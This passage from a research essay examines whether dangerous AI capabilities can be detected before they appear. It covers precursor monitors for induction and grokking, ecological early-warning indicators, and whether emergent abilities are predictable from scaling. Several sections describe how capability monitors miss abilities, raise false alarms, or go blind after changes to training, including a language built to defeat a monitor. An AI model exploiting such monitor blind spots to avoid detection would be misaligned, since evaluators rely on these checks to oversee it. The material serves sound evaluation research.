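The LLC curve thus separated the precursor from the ability without using information about either. But recognising a plateau requires seeing the curve on both sides of it. Hoogland and colleagues also used tests for mechanisms that other researchers had already described to interpret the stages. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages. A smooth LLC curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a narrow skill. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) narrows the measurement to single attention heads and chosen kinds of data, which may make smaller changes visible.

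The LLC also tracks grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) estimates the LLC from training data alone in small networks that learned modular addition. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed. An evaluator watching a single run could recognise the peak only after the LLC had started to fall. The paper does not measure how much warning this would leave, or how often a similar peak appears when no ability follows.

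### Signs that researchers found afterwards

Nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually start with a network that already has an ability, work out the mechanism behind it, and then look for early traces of that mechanism in checkpoints saved during training. This is a good way to study how an ability develops, but it doesn't establish how often a monitor would raise a false alarm or miss a developing ability.

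If every run researchers examine ends with the ability, they cannot tell how often the warning sign appears without it. They also choose the measurement and its threshold after seeing when the ability arrived, which makes the lead time look better than it would have been. If someone checks 100 internal quantities for a bend shortly before a known transition, and each has an independent 5% chance of bending there by luck, the chance of finding at least one bend is 99.4%.

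The abilities studied this way are the ones whose mechanisms researchers managed to understand. Good results on induction and modular addition are therefore weak evidence of how often a precursor can be found.

A proper test of a warning sign applies a rule fixed in advance to new training runs, including some in which the ability never appears, and records the misses, false alarms and lead time. Howe argues that earlier work on warning signs had not done this, and ran such a test for induction.

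### Forecasting induction before it appears

The main experiment used the 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. Howe counted the ability as present once a model was at least 2 nats better at predicting repeated text on two evaluations in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The monitor fired when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

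The 30 runs developed the precursor in almost the same order as they developed the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. The formula based on batch size and context size cannot distinguish between the runs because it predicts the same time for all 30.

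For comparison, Howe tried a monitor that fired when the training loss fell below a threshold, and chose the best threshold with hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired after the ability had appeared. A monitor that fires just as the ability appears will still put the runs in the right order, so a high correlation is not evidence of a long lead time, and anyone proposing a warning sign should report both measures.

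Howe next used the alarm to predict when the ability would appear. Howe used half the runs to set the predicted interval, 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the other half to check it. Howe then published this rule before training new models for two blind tests. A third blind test used a revised rule, also fixed in advance.

| Test | What changed | Runs in which the ability appeared when forecast | False alarms |
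|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the random seed | 15 of 15 | None |
| Blind test 1 | Wider network, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 | None |
| Blind test 2 | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | None |
| Blind test 3 | A new learning rate, with the revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

In the one run where the forecast was wrong, the alarm still came before the ability appeared. The monitor therefore caught all 25 blind cases, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 11% for runs like these.

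Howe revised the rule after finding that the delay between alarm and ability varied. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, or about 2,200 steps. The ability therefore appeared after the original rule's forecast window, and an evaluator might have dismissed a correct alarm as false. But in all 80 runs where Howe could compare the two, the alarm fired after a similar fraction of the steps it took for the ability to appear, with a median of 84%. The revised rule forecasts that the ability will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm fired.

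This rule also limits how long the absence of a warning is reassuring. If the monitor has not fired by step 5,000, any warning must come later, so the ability should not appear before about step 5,550. An evaluator who checks only every 1,000 steps could see no warning at step 5,000 and find the ability already there at step 6,000. Nobody knows why the fraction is close to 84% or whether it applies to other abilities.

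Howe found the same order of events in public language models. In Pythia, the previous-token score was already about ten times its baseline at 1.07 billion tokens, when the models were hardly better at predicting repeated text. In the first generation of OLMo, the precursor was present at 8 billion tokens, but the ability did not reach Howe's threshold until 12 billion. The ability therefore took longer to mature than Aoyama and colleagues had expected, and the public checkpoints may capture more of the transition than they thought. But these models cannot be used to test the forecasts, because each configuration has only one run and all five Pythia series acquired the ability at the same checkpoint.

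### A language that sets off false alarms

Howe's monitor never fired in the 15 runs where induction could not form. In ten of them, the training text contained no repetition, so an induction head had nothing to learn from. In the other five, the network had only one layer.

The lack of false alarms surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition. They did not, because the next token in the artificial language depended only on the current one, so attending to the token before it was useful only when text repeated.

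Howe then designed a language to defeat the monitor. In this version the next token also depended on the previous one, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not induction could form. The monitor fired in all ten runs where induction was impossible, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Real text is probably closer to this second language, because the next word in an English sentence is easier to predict from several words than from the current word alone. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, some heads began to attend more to the previous token while the model was still learning common sequences, well before induction heads formed.

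The fix was to require both a high previous-token score and a slight early improvement in predicting repeated text at the same evaluation. Howe had chosen this combination before seeing the results. It produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In ten runs of the harder language where induction could form, the timing of the warning had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the arrival of the ability, and the warning came a median of 1,900 steps earlier. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the improvement in prediction also misfired in two of ten runs.

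The repaired monitor raised no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 8.7%. Its success in the harder language is encouraging, but Howe designed both the problem and the solution, and other languages may contain traps that nobody has tested.

Requiring two signals before issuing a warning also makes the monitor more likely to miss the ability. Suppose each signal has a 30% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, and their errors are independent. Requiring both lowers the false-alarm rate to 9% but raises the miss rate to 9.75%, because a miss by either signal blocks the warning. If a change in training disables one signal, the monitor will never issue a warning, however strong the other signal is.

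### How a quiet monitor can become blind

In Howe's grokking experiments, the monitor with the fewest false alarms under ordinary training was the one that lost its advance warning after a change in training. It combined a *content signal*, which measured how far the network had organised its internal representations in the way the task requires, with context signals such as the overall size of the weights. In ordinary runs, weight size was a good predictor of whether the network was about to generalise, so including it prevented false alarms in runs where the representations looked promising but the network did not go on to generalise.

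The altered training controlled these quantities directly. One method added a term to the loss that pulls together the representations of inputs with the same answer. Another held the overall size of the weights at a chosen level. Howe's companion paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), reports that limiting the size of the weights made grokking a median of 8.6 times faster in networks learning modular addition.

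In the altered runs, networks generalised at weight sizes where ordinary networks never had. A monitor that had learned from ordinary runs therefore treated those sizes as a sign that generalisation was not about to happen. A monitor based only on weight size had a median lead time of zero. The combined monitor also failed, because it used weight size to suppress alarms. The content signal alone still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning.

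The same thing can happen to any monitor that a developer tunes to avoid false alarms. The developer looks for a property that separates true alarms from false ones in past runs, then lets the monitor fire only when that property is present. The ability may depend on the property, or the two may only have occurred together under the old training recipe. The developer can't tell which from past runs if they all used the same recipe. When the recipe changes, a model can gain the ability without the property, and the monitor doesn't fire.

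Developers also have a reason to tune a monitor too far toward avoiding false alarms. False alarms interrupt work and draw complaints, while a missed ability goes unnoticed until someone finds it another way. A monitor that has stopped detecting anything produces no warnings, just like a working monitor on a harmless model.

The figures below are invented, except for the minimum miss rate of 50%, which follows from a median lead time of zero. They show what an evaluator should conclude when a monitor raises no warning, starting from a 20% chance that the ability is about to appear. The quiet monitor has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the noisy one 30%.

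| Monitor | Miss rate, old recipe | Probability after silence | Miss rate, new recipe | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% | 1.3% | 50% | 11.3% |
| Noisy | 10% | 3.4% | 10% | 3.4% |

The quiet monitor has lower error rates of both kinds under the old recipe, so a developer who tested only on that recipe would choose it. After the change, a lack of warnings from the quiet monitor is much weaker evidence than a lack of warnings from the noisy one.

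Howe revised the monitor to keep some of both advantages. To decide which weight sizes rule out an alarm, it used the range in which earlier research had shown that generalisation was possible, rather than learning from past runs. Under the same altered training, it gave a median of 12,400 steps of warning with no misses. This depended on knowing why weight size matters for grokking, and few abilities are that well understood.

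Even without such knowledge, a developer can reduce the danger by running the unfiltered signal alongside the tuned monitor and investigating when the two disagree. Recording the range of each context signal during the calibration runs also helps. If a signal such as weight size later moves outside its recorded range, the evaluator should treat the monitor as giving no reading until someone has tested it under the new conditions.

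### When nobody knows a precursor

Howe's results cover one ability with a known mechanism, in small models trained mostly on artificial languages. All the experiments ran on a single graphics card. For most dangerous abilities, such as developing software exploits, nobody has identified a counterpart to the previous-token head.

An ability with no known precursor can't have an internal monitor. If monitors for other abilities raise no warning, that doesn't change its probability, unless there is some reason to think the abilities arrive together. Suppose an evaluator is concerned about ten independent abilities, each with a 5% chance of appearing. The chance that at least one will appear is 40%. Two of the abilities have internal monitors, each with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If neither monitor raises a warning, the chance that at least one of the ten will appear falls only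 to 34%. If equally good monitors covered all ten and none raised a warning, it would fall to 5.4%.

General measures such as the LLC are an obvious substitute. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes others that reveal hidden progress during grokking without analyzing the task, but they are harder to interpret. An alarm from such a measure might show that something in the network is changing, but not what. The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured how often these methods miss an ability like the one in question.

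Howe's results with one general measure are a reason for caution. A probe that needed no information about the correct answers gave 34,200 steps of warning in its first validation, which made it look like the best monitor in the study. In a later test with criteria fixed beforehand, it raised false alarms in new runs where the network could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method.

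To get a usable monitor for a new ability, a developer would have to find a precursor in smaller models that acquire the ability, then train further models in which the ability cannot form. Howe thinks a library of such blocked runs would be the most practical option for large developers. Blocking an ability is easiest when it depends on something the developer can remove from the training data, as induction depends on repetition. It would be much harder to block Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software, which was a by-product of more general improvements. Removing the data behind those improvements would produce a model too different to serve as a comparison. For abilities like this, an evaluator has to rely mainly on behavioural tests and a safety buffer, and should record that no internal monitor covered the ability.

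## Transitions that give no advance sign

An evaluator who knows no precursor for an ability might still hope for a general sign that something is about to change. The best-developed candidates come from ecology and climate science, where researchers look for signs that a lake, a fish stock or an ocean current is near a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which it shifts abruptly to a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argue that very different systems give similar signs, largely regardless of the mechanism. But these signs precede only some kinds of abrupt transition, and no one has shown that AI abilities arrive through those kinds.

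### Critical slowing down

A system in a stable state returns to it after small disturbances. Near many tipping points it returns more slowly, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. The simplest model is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where x is the distance from the stable state, λ is the recovery rate (unrelated to the λ of the local learning coefficient), dW is random noise and σ is its strength. Noise adds σ² to the variance of x per unit of time, and recovery removes 2λ times the variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/2λ. The *autocorrelation*, which is the correlation between x and its own value a time τ later, is e^(−λτ).

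If λ falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the variance increases tenfold and the autocorrelation at a lag of one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can measure both without knowing what drives the system.

The most studied tipping point is the *fold*, where a stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear. Near a fold, the system behaves like

dx/dt = r − x²

where r falls slowly as conditions worsen. The stable state is at √r and the recovery rate is 2√r, so λ is 1.0 when r is 0.25 and reaches zero when r does. The clearest signs come late. By the time the variance has doubled, r has covered 75% of the distance to the tipping point, and by the time it has risen tenfold, 99%. Noise will often push the system over before that.

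The theory has worked in experiments. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes yeast populations that recovered more slowly as they approached collapse, and a lake that showed warning signs as researchers added a predator to push it towards a transition. In both cases the researchers had good reason to expect a fold bifurcation before they started.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, count a warning only when variance and autocorrelation both rise, and criticise Scheffer and colleagues for accepting one without the other. If only λ changes, the two must rise together, because the variance divided by the recovery time 1/λ is always σ²/2. A rise in variance alone could just mean stronger noise.

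### Jumps without slowing down

Random noise can push a system from one stable state to another while its recovery rate stays the same. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated this in a system with two stable states and constant conditions, and neither indicator gave any warning before the jump. The recovery rate near each stable state was always 2. A standard approximation puts the average wait for a jump at roughly 13,000 time units, so the chance of one in the next 900 is always about 7%, no matter how calm the record has been.

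Ditlevsen and Johnsen then examined an ice core covering the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age. Variance and autocorrelation did not rise significantly before any of the events, and they concluded that noise had caused the warmings. This inference is weak if the indicators often fail to rise before a real fold in such a record. Boettiger and colleagues also cite a later study with a conflicting conclusion.

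A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to keep up. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) models a system that follows a moving stable state. Its lag equals the speed of the stable state divided by the system's recovery rate, and it tips if the lag exceeds a fixed distance. If the recovery rate is 1 and the distance is 2, the system keeps up at a speed of 1.9 and tips at 2.1. The recovery rate is the same in both cases, so adding noise would produce the same variance and autocorrelation around the moving path.

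Some transitions of this type could still give a sign. In a second model from the same paper, the pull towards the stable state weakens as the lag grows. If the speed rose gradually towards its critical value, recovery would slow as it does near an ordinary fold, but if it jumped past that value, there would be no slow approach to detect.

Warning signs can also fail to appear in systems without a smooth *potential*, a landscape in which the system behaves like a ball settling into a valley. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Hastings and Wysham (2010) in which three species form a food chain across six patches of habitat. The populations fluctuate chaotically, but all survive. A slight increase in environmental noise then wipes out the top predator, and the variance of the populations does not change as the noise nears this threshold.

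*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes systems that recover faster as a transition approaches, so both indicators fall instead of rising. Kefi (2013) found that slowing down also precedes smooth, reversible change, so an alarm does not show that the change will be abrupt.

| What happens | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a fold | Rises | Rises |
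| Chance jump under constant conditions | Flat | Flat |
| Conditions move too fast, constant recovery rate | Flat | Flat |
| Collapse of a chaotic prey population, in a model Boettiger and colleagues describe | Falls | Rises |
| Faster recovery before a transition | Falls | Falls |
| Smooth change with no tipping point | Rises | Rises |
| Stronger noise, no change in stability | Rises | Flat |

A monitor that warns only when both indicators rise would miss four of the five transitions in the first five rows and would also warn about the smooth change.

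Whether a warning sign appears can also depend on which variable is measured. In a model of juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators, warning signs appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the noise acted on juveniles. *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?* disputes the conclusion that such collapses give no warning, and argues that all the variables must be analysed together. That requires measuring all of them and having a model of how they interact.

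### Misses and false alarms under favourable conditions

Even before a genuine fold, the signs can be too weak to detect. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested this on three records: a simulated population, water fleas that experimenters drove towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core from before a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a fold. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two groups. They compared this with a likelihood method, which measures how much better one model explains a record than the other.

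| Record | Measurements | Transitions caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Same, likelihood | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | Same, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

If the prior probability of a transition is 20% and the variance monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, gives no warning, the probability would fall to 16.5% for the simulated population. For the other two records, it would stay at about 20%, because the monitor fires almost equally often on stable systems and on systems approaching a transition.

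The likelihood method did much better and made no errors on the ice core, though by the rule of three its true error rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. These were best-case tests, because the artificial records came from the same kinds of model that the method assumes. Its advantage also depends on the setting, and on the simulated population it raised more false alarms than the variance monitor when both had to catch 90% of transitions.

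Boettiger and Hastings also object to fixing the false-alarm rate at the conventional 5%, because this treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. They recommend plotting the false-alarm rate against the detection rate for every possible threshold. A developer can then choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be.

Early warning indicators have performed less well in the field than in experiments. *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems* (2015), on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, describes work by Burthe and colleagues in which variance and autocorrelation often rose without a later shift, and shifts often came without a prior rise. Successful warnings that chance could not explain were rare.

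### Testing only on systems that collapsed

Many tests of these indicators start from a known collapse and look back for warning signs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can make a useless indicator look good. They simulated populations under constant conditions, where no tipping point was approaching, and selected 266 that had died out by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

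A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick run of bad luck. The start of that run makes the last part of the record more variable and more correlated. Boettiger and Hastings do not count this as a successful warning, because the population is still likely to recover at that point.

The rise comes from the start of the jump itself, so it is consistent with the flat indicators in Ditlevsen and Johnsen's simulation. Whether it shows up depends on how long the jump takes and how often someone measures.

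The fallacy gets its name from court cases in which someone confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. The corresponding mistake here is to confuse the share of collapses preceded by a warning with the share of warnings followed by a collapse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stable systems collapse by chance, and the indicator rises in six of those 10 and in 99 of the other 990. Someone who examines only the collapses would find a 60% success rate, even though only six of the 105 alarms, or 5.7%, came before a collapse.

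The same gap can appear when researchers apply the indicators in a new field. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) studied 9,401 users of a mathematics learning platform and found the signs in 88.2% of students before they stopped practising. That figure alone does not show how often the signs appear in students who carry on. Researchers running experiments can avoid the problem by counting every run, including those in which nothing happens.

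### How far training resembles a lake

The closest match is a network whose weights have nearly settled. Let w be a single weight's small distance from its best value. The loss is then ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise in proportion to η, the learning rate, which sets the size of the algorithm's corrections. This is the linear model in discrete steps, and its autocorrelation from one step to the next is 1 − ηh. If the loss surface flattened before an ability appeared, h would fall and the weight would show critical slowing down.

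Ordinary changes to training also move the indicators. If h is 1 and the developer lowers the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01, the autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.99 although the loss surface hasn't changed. The variance falls by about 90%, so Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule would correctly prevent an alarm. If h also falls to 0.1 while the noise in the corrections before scaling by η stays the same, the two effects on the variance almost cancel, and the rule prevents an alarm even though the surface has flattened. A developer would have to correct for the learning rate, and for the batch size, which affects the noise, before interpreting either indicator.

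More fundamentally, a network in training may not be near a stable state. In Singh and colleagues' toy model of three parts that strengthen one another, performance jumps although no outside condition changes and no stable state disappears. At the starting value of 0.1, a small disturbance to all three parts grows at about 0.2 per unit of time, so the recovery rate is negative from the start and the formula for the variance does not apply. An ability can therefore appear abruptly without the process that the indicators were designed to detect.

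Ashwin and colleagues note that analysing a record for signs of a fold requires conditions to drift much more slowly than the system's slowest recovery, and that recovery to be much slower than all the others. They see no general reason to expect this to hold. It seems especially doubtful for a large network, where many combinations of weights hardly affect the loss and so recover extremely slowly, whether or not the network is about to gain an ability.

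A sudden change to the training recipe, such as new data or the start of post-training, can also cause a transition without warning. The network's conditions change all at once, so measurements from before the change may contain no sign of what follows. Comparing finished models does not help either, because a single benchmark score for each release does not show how any of the models recovers from a disturbance. These indicators therefore could not have forecast a gap like the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

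The analogy is easier to test in AI than in ecology because developers can copy networks. Scheffer and colleagues describe how quickly a system recovers from a small deliberate disturbance as the most direct measure of how close it is to a fold. A developer could disturb the weights in a copy of a checkpoint, continue training it, and time how long the loss takes to recover, without risk to the main run. Developers can also train small networks hundreds of times, with and without the ability.

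### Spectral indicators in neural networks

Physicists have a related approach, which uses quantities that rise sharply near a phase transition, such as the magnetic response of iron near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) derives such a quantity for networks that are about to form or lose one giant cluster of connected nodes. These are not neural networks, and the result depends on a detailed theory of how the clusters change. Nobody has a comparable theory for most AI abilities.

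Hennick and Corlouer (2026) have tried something similar for transitions in learning. Howe reports that they derived *spectral* indicators, which summarise the characteristic values of a matrix, and tested them in four settings. Their main quantity is a "heat capacity", named after the physical property that often peaks at a phase transition. The indicators showed precursors of the transitions, but according to Howe, they did not report lead times, false-alarm rates or calibrated forecasts, or compare the indicators with a simpler monitor.

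The result justifies further investigation, but it does not establish the indicator's miss rate. Even if the indicator had fired in time in all four settings, and the settings were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 53%. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown, because it was not tested on runs without a transition. Howe's own label-free spectral probe failed when it was tested on such runs.

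Until someone measures how often abilities arrive without the advance sign, an evaluator has to allow for that possibility. Suppose half of abilities arrive through a slow approach to a fold, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches all of those but is blind to the rest. Silence can then lower a 20% prior no further than 11.1%, the same floor as for the earlier monitor with an even chance of being blind. If the monitor catches only 25% of the slow approaches, as the variance trend did for the simulated population, one silence lowers the prior from 20% to 18.3%.

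## Smooth growth that nobody predicted

An ability can also grow steadily and still surprise evaluators. Anyone who uses today's scores to answer the future-model question is making a forecast, even if they don't write it down. If the ability arrives sooner than forecast, or the forecast extends the wrong curve, the developer may get no warning, even if the growth looks gradual in hindsight.

### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

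Wei and colleagues described abilities that stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then improve sharply. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers.

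Suppose a task takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^k. For a task with 50 steps:

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

A model's error rate per step could fall quite gradually from 10% to 1%. But a test that counts only finished many-step tasks would show the model going from almost no successes to succeeding more often than not.

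Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only an exact answer counted, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact answers.

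They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had listed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the listed abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the correct option is the model's top choice. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities abruptly by choosing a strict enough metric.

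This is good evidence that all-or-nothing marking produces many of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues do not say that it produces all of them, and they state that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also acknowledge that their formula assumes mistakes are independent, when in fact they are not.

### Changes that stay sharp on a finer scale

Later work found cases that the choice of metric does not explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the pre-training loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size they followed did no better than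 guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. This showed the same threshold, although it can capture partial progress. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved earlier. But it also depends on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong options, so it can improve even when the model gives the correct answer no more probability.

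The scores stayed flat for a long stretch, then climbed gradually past the threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the flat scores could not have predicted from them where the climb would begin.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest one reason for the flat stretch. They sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models on them. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then better. On easy questions, it rose, fell and then rose steadily. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its steady rise, and then overall performance rose quickly.

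One of their hard questions asks which way heat does not flow. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would have been right without the "not", and only 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned the physics but misses the "not" can do worse than one that guesses at random. Wu and Lo used a continuous score throughout. Performance on a set of Persian questions improved smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

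Similar evidence comes from within single models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary.

A network's behaviour can change sharply without a sharp change in any of its parts. According to Barez and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, that their contributions were largely additive, and that the abrupt change came from the total.

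Suppose the logarithm of the correct token's odds (its log-odds) starts at −12, and each of 16 heads adds an amount that grows steadily from 0 to 1.5. The log-odds rise in a straight line from −12 to +12, but the token's probability goes from 5% to 95% in about a quarter of that time. A third of the way through, it is still only 1.8%. Accuracy would stay at zero until the halfway mark, but someone plotting log-odds could extend the line through the earlier points and predict that the model would reach even odds then.

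### A smooth curve found afterwards

Some people took the work on metrics as reassurance about the future. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer as saying that if artificial general intelligence "emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

Finding smooth growth afterward doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with finished models, including large ones that already had the abilities, and found a measure on which the whole series improved smoothly. A forecaster has only the weaker models, and to predict the ability must know which quantity will improve smoothly, how fast it will keep improving, and what level it must reach for a model to have the ability. In the 50-step example, a forecaster who measures 0.90 and then 0.95 can't tell whether the next model will reach 0.98, or whether the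 dangerous task has 50 steps or 500.

Someone who has seen all the scores in almost any rising series can choose a vertical scale that puts them close to a straight line. The line is evidence of predictability only if it also fits scores that the person had not seen when choosing the scale.

A small error in forecasting the reliability of each step can become a large error in forecasting success on the whole task. Suppose a forecaster predicts a reliability of 0.97 per step and the next model reaches 0.99. That is an excellent forecast on the smooth measure, but it implies a 22% success rate on a 50-step task when the actual rate is 61%.

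Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they pointed out that this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made much the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. It does not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so she considers the abilities "still unpredictable".

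An early failure of prediction involved Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest model available, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then scored above chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute, which showed that further scaling was enough.

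*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt under a pass-or-fail score but continuous under a finer one. An evaluator doesn't need to settle that question, because whether there was a warning depends on whether somebody made a usable forecast beforehand. Such forecasts can fail because the link between score and ability is unknown, the rate of growth changes, or training runs differ, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

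### An unknown link between score and ability

Developers can forecast the average loss well, but most of them want to know what a model will be able to do. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability disappears. The team included all three researchers behind the "mirage" paper.

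Researchers tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further, and using the Brier score did not restore them.

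Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4%, exactly as forecast, but also raises a wrong option from 1% to 6%, so it now answers incorrectly.

Long tasks have a similar problem, because average reliability does not show how mistakes are distributed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, completes 8% of 50-step tasks. A model that makes no mistakes on half of the tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the rest has the same average but completes about 50%. If the first model learns to notice and repair 80% of its mistakes, it completes 61% without getting any better at its first attempts, so a monitor that tracks only first attempts would show no change.

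*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or rose suddenly.

The pattern also depended on how each study was set up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scaled cleanly in one study but irregularly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no apparent trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of loss, but showed one in a study with a wider range. An evaluator who sees a flat line should therefore check how much the models differ in loss before concluding that scale does not help.

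Suppose that 61% of dangerous abilities scale irregularly and that forecasts based on smaller models miss all of them. By the earlier formula for a blind monitor, no number of reassuring forecasts could then lower a 20% prior below 13.2%. The real share may be quite different. The 46 tasks are ordinary benchmarks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say their result describes current practice, which better methods might improve.

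### A growth rate that changes

A forecaster can choose the right measure and still misjudge how fast it will grow. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest so far was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

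Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November results come from a harder set of tasks, so they do not directly show which of her two estimates was closer.

Her January reasoning was sensible, and she had allowed for some acceleration. But different growth rates look alike at first. The table starts from a five-hour horizon and assumes perfectly smooth exponential growth in every row.

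| Doubling time | Horizon after 2.5 months | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.7 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 7.7 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 months | 11.9 hours | 320 hours |

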